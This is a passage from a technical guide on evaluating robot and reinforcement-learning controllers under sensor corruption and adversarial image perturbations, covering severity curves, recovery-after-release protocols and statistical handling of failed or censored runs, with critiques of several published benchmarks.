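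Test episodes have to be long enough for failures to appear, particularly near the limit. Suppose the capped plant, the one with the weak motor, counts as failed when x passes 2 in either direction. Starting from zero, it fails at step 29 with a permanent offset of 1 and at step 56 with a permanent offset of 0.85. With the smaller offset, it would pass a 50-step test, although it was already beyond recovery at step 10.

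The tester then repeats the sweep, corrupting the readings at every second step, then every fourth, then every sixth. For each combination of corruption size and frequency, the tester should record the failure rate and the return.

When a controller doesn't read its sensors at every step, the tester should count exposure by the images it uses, not by steps. OpenVLA-OFT, the robot-arm model described earlier, uses one image for every eight steps. If corruption hits every fourth step, starting with one at which the model takes in an image, every image it uses is corrupted. If corruption hits every sixth step from the same starting point, one image in three is corrupted.

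### The severity curve and the critical size

Plotting performance against the size of the corruption gives a severity curve. Many papers reduce it to one number, the area under the curve. Let P₀, P₁, …, P_K be the average performance at sizes ε₀, ε₁, …, ε_K, with ε₀ = 0. Joining the points with straight lines gives

area = Σ ½(P_k + P_{k+1})(ε_{k+1} − ε_k),

where the sum runs over the gaps between neighbouring sizes. Dividing by the width of the sweep, ε_K − ε₀, and by a reference score, such as the best possible one, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The normalised area is simply the average performance over the range of sizes.

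The critical size is the smallest corruption at which the failure rate reaches a limit stated in advance. The specification for the walking robot allowed falls in under 2% of runs, so its critical size is the smallest corruption at which falls reach 2%. A sweep can only place the critical size between two tested sizes, and the tester should report both.

These two measures can lead to very different conclusions. The table below compares two invented walking controllers. Controller A slows down as the corruption grows but rarely falls. Controller B either walks perfectly or falls immediately and earns nothing. The table gives return as a fraction of the clean return.

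| Size of corruption | A: return | A: falls | B: return | B: falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 1% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 1% | 0.45 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1% | 0.10 | 90% |
| Normalised area | 0.80 | | 0.80 | |

Both controllers have an area of 0.80, but B's critical size is between 0.3 and 0.4, while A never reaches the 2% limit in this sweep. The area also depends on where the sweep stops. If it had stopped at 0.3, B would have looked clearly better, with an area of 1.00 to A's 0.88. B may be the right choice for a machine whose sensors can never be off by more than 0.2. But if the errors can reach twice that size, B falls in more than half its runs at that level.

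Real controllers can differ in this way too. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) compared controllers trained by different methods on a version of the CartPole task. When a disturbance began suddenly and then stayed, a controller trained with SAC scored slightly higher than one trained with PPO if the disturbance was small, but failed quickly as the researchers increased its size.

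### ARB4WM: corrupted images and controllers with memory

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark that covers much the same questions as a pre-deployment test. It tests whether a controller fails under persistent corruption, whether the controller recovers after early corruption stops, and whether simple input filters still protect it when the attacker adapts to them. It also examines which internal part of the controller the attack disrupts.

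They test four agents from the Dreamer family: Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. A Dreamer agent compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, combines this with a memory of earlier images and actions, and uses the result to choose its next action. During training, it also learns to predict how its surroundings will change and practises choosing actions in the situations it predicts.

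The tests use 20 simulated tasks. Ten come from MetaWorld, where a robot arm does things like pressing a button or closing a window, and the score is the success rate. The other ten come from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes walking, reaching and balancing, with scores up to 1,000. Each result is the average of 20 runs, with the same 20 seeds used throughout. The white-box attacker can change every pixel by up to ε. It computes the change from the network's gradients, either in one step or in ten smaller ones.

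The next table gives the clean scores and the normalised areas when the corruption affects every image. "Random" is random noise within the same budget. "Optimised" is an attack that increases the difference between the internal state the agent predicts and the one it infers from the image.

| Tasks | Agent | Clean | Random | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | Dreamer | 1.00 | 0.916 | 0.548 |
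| MetaWorld | R2-Dreamer | 0.98 | 0.873 | 0.651 |
| MetaWorld | Dreamer-InfoNCE | 1.00 | 0.930 | 0.656 |
| MetaWorld | Dreamer-Pro | 0.97 | 0.626 | 0.389 |
| Control Suite | Dreamer | 0.943 | 0.804 | 0.402 |
| Control Suite | R2-Dreamer | 0.929 | 0.819 | 0.421 |
| Control Suite | Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.903 | 0.763 | 0.382 |
| Control Suite | Dreamer-Pro | 0.859 | 0.597 | 0.301 |

The optimised attack harms every agent's performance far more than random noise does. On MetaWorld, random noise lowers Dreamer's performance by about 0.08, while the optimised attack lowers it by 0.45. A tester who used only random noise would have concluded that Dreamer handles corruption rather well.

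The optimised column probably understates the danger, because its attack was the most damaging of the benchmark's five in only 4 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. The areas also average the one-step version of the attack with the ten-step version, which is usually stronger.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues argue that the gap reflects more than ordinary sensitivity to image corruption, because the attacks exploit particular directions in which the network is weak. This explanation fits most of the table, but it fits Dreamer-Pro less well. On MetaWorld, random noise alone lowers Dreamer-Pro's score from 0.97 to 0.626, and the optimised attack lowers it by a further 0.24. Random noise therefore accounts for more than half of the loss, so anyone deploying this controller has reason to worry about a faulty camera as well as an attacker.

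The paper calls its areas clean-normalised, but it divides every agent's result by the same constant, 1,000 on the Control Suite and 1 on MetaWorld. A lower clean score therefore reduces an agent's area even if the corruption has no effect. Dreamer-Pro, for example, would get only about 0.86 on the Control Suite. Readers comparing agents can account for this by checking the clean column too, or by dividing each agent's area by its own clean score.

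### Every second, fourth or sixth image

To test exposure, Zhang, Tan and colleagues used only four tasks, all from the Control Suite, and budgets of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. They also ran attacks limited to the first or second half of an episode, which are more relevant to recovery. The figures below are averages over the four agents, calculated from the published results for random noise and for the same optimised attack as before.

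| Images corrupted | Random | Optimised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every one | 0.890 | 0.553 | 0.337 |
| Every second | 0.918 | 0.784 | 0.134 |
| Every fourth | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.015 |
| Every sixth | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.005 |

When every fourth image is corrupted, the difference is 0.015, whereas it would be about 0.084 if the harm were proportional to the number of corrupted images. Corrupting every second image still does substantial damage, but at every fourth or sixth image the optimised attack is hardly worse than noise. *ARB4WM* attributes this to the clean images, which correct the agent's memory if enough of them arrive between the corrupted ones.

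A controller needs no memory to behave like this, because the plant can produce the same pattern. Suppose the capped plant again starts from zero, with an offset of 1 whenever the sensor is bad. When every reading was bad, the plant was beyond recovery at step 8. If every second reading is bad, beginning with the first, it is beyond recovery at step 27, after 14 bad readings. If only every fourth reading is bad, x stays within 0.12 of zero, however long the test lasts. Three clean steps undo almost all of the push from one bad step, but a single clean step does not.

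So the benchmark's results can't show whether the agents' memory or the physics of the tasks is responsible. They also don't show that a controller can tolerate bad readings a quarter of the time. Eight bad readings followed by 24 clean ones have the same share of corruption as one bad reading in four, but they put the capped plant beyond recovery. A tester should therefore run tests with the bad readings spread out and with them bunched together. Real faults are often bunched, since a loose cable or a low sun tends to spoil many consecutive readings.

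Four tasks are too few to establish "every fourth image" as a general safety threshold. The threshold will depend on how fast the plant diverges, how often the controller acts and how strong the attack is.

### Controllers that read joint states

Many controllers read positions, angles and speeds directly instead of using cameras, so an attacker has a handful of numbers to alter rather than thousands of pixels.

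Glossop and colleagues ran an early set of sweeps on such controllers. Their four cart-pole controllers read the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. They trained two by ordinary methods and two against an adversary that pushed the system around, with no other disturbances during training. Then they disturbed the observations, the commands and the physical system separately, raising each disturbance from zero until all four controllers failed.

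When the observations were corrupted, the effect depended heavily on how the disturbance changed over time. All four controllers coped fairly well with white noise, which changes at random at every step. A false reading that lasted only two steps did little harm, even when it was very large. A sustained step change did much more damage than white noise. Sawtooth and triangle waves, which rise gradually and repeat throughout the episode, soon drove the score to zero. The controllers trained against an adversary did no better overall than the ordinary ones.

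The scoring has two weaknesses that other tests could easily repeat. First, all 25 test episodes began from the same state. If the disturbance is also identical each time, as with the sustained step, and neither the controller nor the simulator has any randomness, the 25 episodes may amount to one episode repeated. Second, the score divides each episode's return by the number of steps it lasted. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so a controller that earns 0.9 a step for 20 steps and then drops the pole scores the same as one that earns 0.9 a step for all 250. In one comparison, Glossop and colleagues noticed from replaying the runs that some controllers failed more often than others, which a column of failure counts would have shown directly.

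*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent benchmark that covers far more machines. It has over 60 tasks, with machines ranging from simple walkers to a humanoid with two dexterous hands. Its software can disturb the observations, the commands or the surroundings, and users can choose when the disturbance acts, for instance at every step or at fixed intervals.

A controller trained by PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, received sensor readings with added Gaussian noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15. Its return fell quickly as the noise grew, particularly when the noise appeared only at test time. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, corruption every 50 steps reduced the return more than corruption every 100 steps.

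Disturbances had an effect even at these long intervals, whereas one bad image in four had little effect in ARB4WM. But the comparison is loose, because Gu and colleagues can also apply disturbances during training, and part of the decline on Ant may come from poorer learning. They used three seeds for single robots and mostly present results as plots of return, which don't show how many times the robots fell.

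The two studies disagree about whether it helps to train with noise. Glossop and colleagues found that noise on the observations during training reduced the return to nearly zero, and that controllers trained without noise usually did best, even in noisy tests. In the HalfCheetah study, training with the noise reduced its effect. Neither result shows whether training with noise would help on another machine. A test report should list the corruptions that the controller met in training, because passing a test on familiar noise is weak evidence that the controller can handle an unfamiliar bias.

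A test report should also say whether the corruption was active during the test. Gu and colleagues usually measure robustness by performance in the original environment. In one of their experiments, the controllers learned from corrupted rewards and then ran without corruption. This shows whether controllers can learn despite bad data, but not whether the finished controller performs well when its readings are bad.

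### Mistakes that make a controller look safer than it is

**The corruption never reaches the network.** Software usually processes sensor readings before the network receives them, and it can remove the corruption without any warning. If the software limits pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, brightening a white pixel changes nothing. If it rounds images to 256 brightness levels, it can erase a change smaller than half a level. Many training libraries also subtract a running average from each reading. If this average keeps updating during the test, it slowly absorbs a constant bias until the network receives nearly normal numbers.

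If the processing that protects the network from corrupted readings will also run on the real machine, the test should include it. Relying on processing that exists only in the test software is a mistake. To avoid this, the tester logs the network's inputs, passes the uncorrupted readings through a separate copy of the same processing, and reports the difference as the actual size of the corruption.

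The cart-pole readings also use different units: metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. Adding 0.1 to all four puts the measured cart position off by 10 centimetres and the measured pole angle off by nearly 6 degrees. The same ε can be trivial for one sensor and enormous for another, so a specification should give the error size for each sensor in physical units.

**The noise changes at every step, but the real fault doesn't.** Independent errors partly cancel, which is why random noise typically moved the uncapped plant only a third as far as a constant offset did. Slowly varying noise falls in between. If the errors are still uniform between −1 and 1, and ρ is the correlation between one error and the next, falling off geometrically after that, the variance of x on this plant is

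0.16 × (1 + 0.5ρ)/(1 − 0.5ρ).

With ρ = 0 this gives a typical deviation of 0.40, as before. With ρ = 0.9 the deviation rises to 0.65, although the noise is no larger at any single step. As ρ approaches 1, the deviation approaches 0.69, the value that an offset drawn once per episode would produce. A test with noise should therefore include both slowly and quickly varying noise, and a constant bias in each direction.

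Noise can also contain a bias that nobody intended. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues gave the Ant controller uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8. This noise averages 0.5, so it is equivalent to a constant bias of 0.5 plus uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3. A tester who recorded it only as "uniform noise" would attribute the effect of the bias to the noise.

**The return can stay high while the robot exceeds its safety limits.** A reward for forward speed keeps accumulating while a motor overheats, unless the designer included temperature in the reward. Gu and colleagues include nine tasks that record a safety cost alongside the return, for example when a robot exceeds a speed limit or falls. A sweep should produce a separate severity curve for each limit. The machine's critical size is the smallest critical size on any of these curves. If a robot begins to exceed its torque limit at a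 gyroscope bias of 0.3 radians per second and begins to fall at 0.7, its critical size is 0.3.

The tester must calculate these violations from the plant's true state. Test software sometimes passes the corrupted observation to every later stage, including the code that checks the limits. If a speed sensor reads 0.5 metres per second too low, a robot moving at 1.4 is logged at 0.9, which is under a limit of 1.0. Larger corruption would make the robot look even safer. In simulation, the tester can read the true state directly. On hardware, the tester needs an independent measurement, such as an external tracking system that the corruption can't reach.

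## Testing recovery after the corruption stops

To see what a controller does when its sensors start working again, the tester corrupts its observations for a set number of steps, k, then restores clean observations and lets the run continue. A sweep with corruption that never stops can't show this. Only the part of the run after the corruption stops counts towards the recovery result.

### The release protocol

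1. Pick a starting state and a random seed, and run the controller on clean observations until the corruption is due to begin.
2. Corrupt the observations for k steps.
3. Stop the corruption and change nothing else.
4. Keep running for a fixed time that covers the recovery deadline and the period for which the plant must then stay within tolerance.
5. Repeat from the same start and seed with other values of k, including k = 0.

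The controller keeps its memory when the corruption stops, because nobody resets a real robot when its lens clears. The software around the controller also keeps running without a reset. Suppose a running average has absorbed 0.3 of a sensor's bias. After the corruption stops, the software still subtracts that 0.3 from correct readings, so the network receives readings with an error in the opposite direction until the average adjusts. If the deployed robot will use the same running average, the test should include this after-effect.

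Controllers that act in chunks also respond late. OpenVLA-OFT, the robot-arm model from earlier, may receive its last corrupted image just before the release and act on it for another 0.4 seconds. The deadline still runs from the release, but the tester should also log when the first command based on a clean image arrives.

The time after the release must be the same for every k. In an episode of fixed length, longer corruption leaves less time to finish the task, so the success rate falls as k grows even if the controller recovers instantly. The walking robot in the specification needs 25 of its 40 seconds to cover 20 metres. If a fault made it stand still for 20 seconds and it then walked perfectly, it would cover only 16 metres and the test would record a failure. The tester therefore restarts the full time allowance at the release in every run.

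As in the sweep, the tester compares each corrupted run with a clean run from the same start, here the k = 0 run. The clean run has to be as long as the longest corrupted run so that it covers the full length of each one.

Changing k also changes when the corruption stops. If the corruption always starts at second 5, a one-second exposure may end while a robot arm is still reaching for a cup, and a five-second exposure may end while the arm is lifting the cup. A lower recovery rate after five seconds of corruption could then be due to the longer exposure or to the corruption stopping at a harder point in the task. Repeating some tests with a fixed stop time and different start times separates these two effects.

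### Why whole-episode scores mislead

Suppose the corruption covers the first half of an episode. One controller scores 0.5 per step during the corruption and 1.0 afterwards. Another scores 0.9 and then 0.6. Both average 0.75 over the episode, but the first recovers completely, while the second does worse after its sensors return to normal. The second may have drifted during the corruption towards a state from which it can't return, as the capped plant does, with little effect on its score at the time.

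In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues study recovery by attacking either the first or second half of the frames and scoring the whole episode. They think an agent that fails to recover from a first-half attack has probably stored the early corruption in its memory, and they conclude that early attacks are especially harmful.

Dreamer's scores are a good test of this reading. Its normalised area is 0.585 when the optimised attack from the earlier tables (DCA in the paper) hits every frame, 0.748 when it hits the first half and 0.802 when it hits the second. The table below converts these scores into losses. This conversion is not from the paper, and it depends on Dreamer's clean score for the four tasks in this experiment. That score probably lies between 0.943, Dreamer's average over all ten Control Suite tasks, and the maximum of 1, so the table uses both values.

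| | Clean score 0.943 | Clean score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, every frame attacked | 0.358 | 0.415 |
| Half of that loss | 0.179 | 0.208 |
| Loss, first half attacked | 0.195 | 0.252 |
| Loss, second half attacked | 0.141 | 0.198 |
| First-half loss beyond half the full loss | 0.016 | 0.045 |

If Dreamer never recovered, a first-half attack would do roughly as much damage as an attack lasting the whole episode, and the score would be near 0.585. The actual score is 0.163 higher, so on average Dreamer does much better in the second half once the attack stops. If Dreamer recovered instantly, and the reward at risk were spread evenly over the episode, the first-half attack would lower the score by half as much as the full attack. The actual drop is at most about 0.04 larger than that.

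Such a small excess could come from damage that outlasts the attack or from an uneven spread of reward across the episode. With a clean score of 0.965, for example, the losses from the two half-episode attacks add up exactly to the full loss of 0.380, and the first-half attack accounts for 57% of it. Perhaps 57% of the reward that the attack can destroy falls in the first half, because an agent is easier to disrupt before it has settled into its task. A controller that recovered instantly would then get the same three scores.

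Even if all of the excess came from lasting damage, the average would not show how the damage was spread across runs. With a clean score of 1, an excess of 0.045 is about 9% of the reward available in the second half. Every run could have lost 9% of that reward, or one run in eleven could have lost all of it. The second possibility is far worse for somebody deploying a robot. A tester can tell which happened by logging the reward at every step and counting failures after the release.

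### The recovery rate at each exposure length

The recovery rate for a given k is the share of runs that recover within the deadline after k corrupted steps. The next table gives this rate for the capped plant, with a constant sensor offset of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1. The eleven starting states are evenly spaced from −0.5 to 0.5.

| Corrupted steps (k) | Recovered within 10 clean steps | Recovered within 40 clean steps |
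|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| 4 | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| 6 | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| 8 | 3 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| 10 | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| 12 | 1 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

The rate declines gradually because it averages over starts that each have a different sharp threshold. The threshold is four bad steps for a start at −0.5, eight for a start at zero and 15 for a start at 0.5. A tester who sees such a curve should therefore look at individual starts before concluding that a slightly longer fault does only slightly more harm.

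The start at 0.5 also shows why the clean partner is useful. For the first six steps, the motor pushes as hard as it can in the right direction in both runs, so the corrupted and correct commands are both −0.1 and the runs are identical. If the offset stops after four steps, the plant is outside its tolerance at the release, but so is the clean partner, which shows that the corruption isn't the cause.

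The values of k should be close together where the recovery rate falls steeply. The walking robot's specification lists exposures of 0.2, 1 and 5 seconds, or 10, 50 and 250 steps. If the robot recovered in 97% of runs after 50 steps and 20% after 250, the tester would add exposures of 100, 150 and 200 steps.

Some runs fail before the corruption stops, and the tester has to decide whether to count them in the recovery rate. In an invented example with 100 runs per condition, 98 robots are still standing after one second of corruption, and 90 recover. After five seconds, 40 are standing and 38 recover. The recovery rate among robots still standing rises from 92% to 95%, but the share of all runs that end in recovery falls from 90% to 38%. The first rate rises because the longer corruption has already knocked over the robots in the most difficult states, leaving the easier cases. A report should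 give both rates, because the first describes recovery itself and the second describes what the robot's owner will experience.

There is still little published evidence on how recovery depends on exposure length. Wu and colleagues provide one data point for sensor corruption. Their robot arm finished its task in 36.2% of runs after five corrupted chunks. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, tested a fault in the robot's body. They locked a joint of a simulated arm for different numbers of steps, then freed it and let the controller continue from wherever the arm had ended up. The robot completed its task less often the longer the joint had been locked. Jo and colleagues attribute this to the arm having moved too far from the states it passes through in normal operation.

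While the joint is locked, the cameras and joint sensors still report the arm's position accurately, so the controller can in principle detect that the arm isn't following its commands. A frozen joint sensor, by contrast, would hide this error. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a displaced state can prevent recovery by itself, but it doesn't test a controller whose memory is full of false readings.

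The paper also does not specify whether every run had the same number of steps left once the joint was free. If longer faults left fewer steps, some of the decline could be due to having less time to recover.

The choice of joint probably matters as well. In a separate test, Jo and colleagues locked one joint for the entire episode. The success rate of π0.5, one of their two controllers, dropped from 96.6% to an average of 48.4% across the seven joints. It still succeeded 86.9% of the time with the sixth joint locked, but never with the second joint locked, partly because many tasks then become physically impossible. Freeing that joint makes the tasks possible again if the objects are still within reach. A release test can therefore provide information about the controller in cases where a permanent fault would make any controller fail.

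### What counts as recovery

Engineers can write recovery criteria precisely in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities behave over time. Let φ be the statement that the plant is within its tolerance. F with the subscript [0, α] means "at some moment in the next α seconds", and G with the subscript [0, β) means "throughout the next β seconds". The walking robot's recovery rule, which allows 3 seconds to get within tolerance and requires 1 second of staying there, becomes

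F_[0,3] G_[0,1) φ,

evaluated at the release.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this logic to divide resilience into two parts. Recoverability is how soon the system satisfies φ again after a violation, and durability is how long it then goes on satisfying it. Their formula is

¬φ U_[0,α] G_[0,β) φ,

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The plant may be outside its tolerance until some moment within the next α seconds, and from that moment it must stay inside for at least β seconds.

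They also grade each run with a pair of numbers. If the plant first returns after t_rec seconds and then stays for t_dur seconds, the pair is

(α − t_rec, t_dur − β).

The first number is the time left before the deadline, and the second is how much longer the plant stayed than required. Here are three invented runs of the walking robot, each observed for 10 seconds after the release, with α = 3 and β = 1.

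| Run | What happens | Recoverability | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns at 2.5 s and stays to the end | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | Returns at 0.5 s and leaves 1.2 s later | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Passes through at 0.8 s for 0.1 s, then returns at 1.5 s and stays | 2.2 | −0.9 |

Run 2 recovers faster than run 1 but doesn't stay recovered, so combining the results into a single score would require weighing recovery speed against durability. Run 1's durability of 6.5 is a lower bound, because the recording stopped while the robot was still within its tolerance.

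Run 3 fails the formula of Chen and colleagues, which requires the first return to last. It passes the walking robot's rule, which accepts any lasting return that begins before the deadline. A machine that normally overshoots a little as it settles should have the more lenient rule. The stricter rule makes more sense if every crossing is harmful, for example because a robot arm's tool hits something each time.

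*P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule of this kind to a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which copies recorded human motions on stairs, slopes and other terrain. Two seconds into a ten-second run, a horizontal force of 50 to 200 newtons pushes the robot's pelvis for 0.2 seconds. The robot is within tolerance when its heading is less than 30° from that of the recorded motion and its horizontal velocity is within 0.5 metres per second of the recorded velocity. To count as recovered, it must reach tolerance within 3 or 5 seconds of the end of the push, with at least a second of the run left, and stay there until the run ends. Runs that end early count as failures.

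As in the experiment by Jo and colleagues, the disturbance acts on the body and the sensors keep working. But the scoring rule would work just as well for a sensor fault, and the results help show how such a rule behaves. The next table compares the controller by Wang and colleagues with two others, UFO and PMT, on a set of motions balanced across six categories such as walking and dancing. The last column gives the share of runs in which the robot left its tolerance during the second before the push.

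| Controller | Recovered within 3 s | Recovered within 5 s | Out of tolerance before the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-BFM | 57.0% | 69.5% | 20.3% |
| UFO | 22.5% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| PMT | 0.9% | 1.1% | 99.0% |

PMT was already failing to follow the motion in nearly every run before the push, so its poor recovery results show very little about how it responds to pushes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against attributing the differences between controllers to the push alone. Their test records violations before the push but doesn't exclude those runs, and one second is a short sample of normal behaviour. A complete run from the same start without a push would show whether the robot would have been within its tolerance during the recovery period anyway. The tester could then report a separate recovery rate for the starts where the robot was within tolerance without a push.

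Recovery rates also depend on the deadline. Extending it from 3 to 5 seconds adds 12.5 percentage points to P-BFM's rate and 5.9 to UFO's, widening the gap between them from 34.5 points to 41.1. Wang and colleagues publish results for both deadlines, so readers can use the one that suits their machine.

Requiring the robot to stay within tolerance until the end of the run gives a robot that recovers quickly more opportunity to fail. One that recovers as soon as the push ends has to stay within tolerance for 7.8 seconds, while one that takes 5 seconds has to stay there for only 2.8. A longer run would also turn some successes into failures without any change in the controller. A fixed holding time avoids both problems, and the tester can count later relapses separately.

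The tolerance covers only heading and horizontal velocity. Wang and colleagues caution that their recovery rate doesn't measure recovery from falls, since the robot doesn't have to be upright. In principle, a robot lying on its side could satisfy the rule while the recorded motion is slow enough. The walking robot's specification prevents this by including body tilt in the tolerance and counting falls as failures.

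### Recovery time and runs that end early

Two controllers can have the same recovery rate at a five-second deadline even if one usually recovers in half a second and the other in four. They differ in recovery time, which is measured from when the corruption stops to the start of the first period within tolerance that lasts for the required holding time. Runs that never recover have no recovery time, and how a tester handles them can change the result considerably.

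In an invented example, ten runs are each due to last 10 seconds after the corruption stops. Two robots fall, after 0.3 and 0.4 seconds. Five recover, after 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6 seconds. One robot is still swaying when its recording ends at 3 seconds because the disk is full. The last two are still swaying at 10 seconds.

The median recovery time of the five robots that recovered is 2 seconds. This figure makes the controller look quick because it excludes every run in which the robot didn't recover. A controller that either recovered at once or fell over would score very well on this measure.

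Statisticians would call the run with the full disk censored, because the robot hadn't recovered by 3 seconds and nobody knows what it did next. Dropping the run would discard three seconds of data, and counting it as a failure would be too harsh. Survival analysis assumes that the censored run would have gone on like the others still in progress. At 3 seconds, four other robots were upright and had not recovered. Two of them later recovered and two didn't, so the censored run counts as half a recovery. The estimated recovery rate by the end of the test is therefore 5.5 out of 10, or 55%.

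The two falls need different treatment and should stay in the calculation as runs that never recover. A fallen robot that can't get up won't recover a few seconds later, so its outcome is known, but if the robot can get up, a fall needn't end the run. The Kaplan–Meier curve, the best-known method of survival analysis, is misleading if the tester marks falls as censored, because it then treats the fallen robots as if they would have recovered as often as the upright ones. The next table compares the two ways of counting falls.

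| Time after release | Upright, not yet recovered | Recover at this time | Total recovered, falls as failures | Total recovered, falls as censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 | 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 s | 6 | 1 | 30% | 37.5% |
| 4 s | 4 | 1 | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| 6 s | 3 | 1 | 55% | 68.8% |

The 68.8% in the last row is impossible, because at most six of the ten robots recovered, even counting the one whose recording is incomplete. With falls counted as failures, the curve first passes 50% at 6 seconds. This is the median recovery time over all the runs, and it is three times the median for the robots that recovered. The fourth column uses the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which standard statistical software includes under "competing risks".

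In *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) define a recovery time for robot arms that assemble parts. They disturb the arm or the part, for instance by shifting the gripper 5 millimetres or applying a brief force during insertion. The recovery time ends at the first frame in which the controller's action is back within 1.5 standard deviations of its normal action for that phase of the task. Several captions label their numbers "illustrative pending verification", so the definition is more useful than the results.

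Singh and colleagues censor any run that fails within 500 milliseconds of the disturbance. In the example, this would censor both falls and raise the estimated recovery rate from 55% to 68.8%. The fastest failures are often the worst, so this rule removes the runs that are most important to count in a safety test. They also censor runs that exceed the task's time limit, which is reasonable, and runs in which their software can't identify the task's current phase. Censoring runs for this last reason is riskier, because the software is more likely to fail to identify the phase when a run is going badly, and the standard methods assume that censoring is unrelated to the outcome. They report the median recovery time of the uncensored runs alone, which has the same flaw as the 2-second median above.

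They measure recovery time from the controller's actions, which can return to normal before the plant does. For example, if an arm drops a connector but keeps making the usual insertion movements with an empty gripper, it counts as recovered. They also stop timing at the first frame with a normal action, even if later actions are abnormal. Measuring the part's position, and requiring it to stay close to where it should be, would solve both problems.

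If every recording lasts beyond the deadline and the holding time, no run is censored and the recovery rate is just the fraction of runs that recovered. Testers can nearly always arrange this in simulation. On hardware they often can't, because somebody may have to stop the robot before it hits a wall. A run stopped to prevent a crash should count as a failure, because it was stopped for going badly.

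### Ranking controllers by recovery

The controller that does best from ordinary starting states doesn't necessarily recover best. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 intermediate states from simulated manipulation tasks in which something had already gone wrong, such as a gripper holding an object badly or reaching for the wrong one. Some states came from failed runs of existing controllers, some from runs with random errors added to the first 150 actions, and some from people steering the robot into trouble by hand. To recreate a state, the benchmark resets the task and replays the recorded actions up to that point. The controller under test then takes over, with the same instruction and a full new allowance of steps.

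On the LIBERO tasks, a controller called UnifoLM succeeded more often than π0.5 from ordinary starts (98.8% against 94.2%) but less often from these states (48.0% against 64.4%). All six controllers in the comparison succeeded at least 85% of the time from ordinary starts, but none recovered more than 64.4% of the time.

Li, Zhao and colleagues kept only states of medium difficulty, from which four reference controllers had succeeded in between 2 and 18 of 20 attempts, so these recovery rates do not estimate how often a robot would recover in service. They removed the easy and hopeless states to make the benchmark better at telling controllers apart. The ranking also depends on the mix of states. On the benchmark's other platform, RoboTwin, LingBot-VA had the highest recovery rate when every state counted equally, but Fast-WAM came first when each of nine categories of trouble counted equally.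 A tester comparing controllers over several exposure lengths also has to choose weights, which is a good reason to publish the rate for each k.

*RoboRecover* also provides something like the solvability check in the walking robot's specification. On RoboTwin, controllers recovered from 15% to 20% of the states that their own failures had produced, while the best of the other controllers recovered from 58% to 70% of them. Most of these states were therefore recoverable, and the failure to recover was due to the original controller. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original controllers, because the states came from runs in which they had already failed once and the best alternative was chosen after the results were known.

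When Li, Zhao and colleagues started π0.5 at 30 steps before the chosen point, when less had gone wrong, its success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0%. Similarly, in the locked-joint experiment, the robot was easier to rescue after shorter faults.

*RoboRecover* leaves out an important part of recovery from sensor corruption, which is the controller's memory of the corrupted observations. Each controller starts with a fresh history when it takes over. A robot whose camera has just cleared has both a displaced arm and a misleading memory, and either may prevent it from recovering. A controller could therefore do well on the benchmark and still fail after a real sensor fault because it continues to act on what it saw before the camera cleared.

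## Finding out why a controller does not recover

A controller may fail to recover because the corruption has driven the plant into a state that is hard to return from, because the controller's memory still contains bad readings, or because the run ended too soon. Each cause needs a different repair. Clearing the memory won't help an arm that has dropped a cup out of reach, and a faster attack detector would do little for a robot that only needed another five seconds. A recovery rate doesn't show which cause was responsible, so the tester needs pairs of runs that differ only in plant state, only in memory or only in run length.

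### Removing a patch at matched moments

Wu and colleagues come closest to isolating the plant's contribution. Their main controller, OpenVLA-OFT, computes each chunk of commands from the current observation, so it has no memory of an adversarial patch once the images are clean again. The attacker optimised a 50 × 50 pixel patch in advance and pasted it at a fixed place in both camera views. When the patch stayed for the whole episode, success on LIBERO-Long fell from 91% to 9%, compared with 80% for a random patch of the same size. On LIBERO-Goal, another suite of ten simulated tasks, the optimised patch cut success from 94% to 20%, while the random patch did not reduce it.

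To measure recovery, they saved the simulation at chosen points between chunks, removed the patch, and let the same controller continue with clean images. They did this for five versions of each episode:

- **Attacked:** the optimised patch is in view.
- **Random patch:** a patch with random content covers the same part of the images.
- **Deviation-matched:** the images are clean, but each command contains an added error. Its average size equals that of the error the optimised patch caused at the same point, and its direction is random and changes with every chunk.
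- **Fixed-direction:** the errors have the same sizes but keep one random direction for the whole episode.
- **Clean:** nothing is wrong.

All five versions resume at the same step of the episode, so they have the same number of steps left. Exposure is counted from the onset, when the patch starts to change the commands noticeably. Wu and colleagues require the change to exceed a threshold in two consecutive chunks. Only 5% of the changes caused by random patches exceed that threshold. The table gives the share of runs that finished the task after the release. The clean version always finished.

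| Suite | Chunks after onset | Attacked | Fixed-direction | Deviation-matched | Random patch | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
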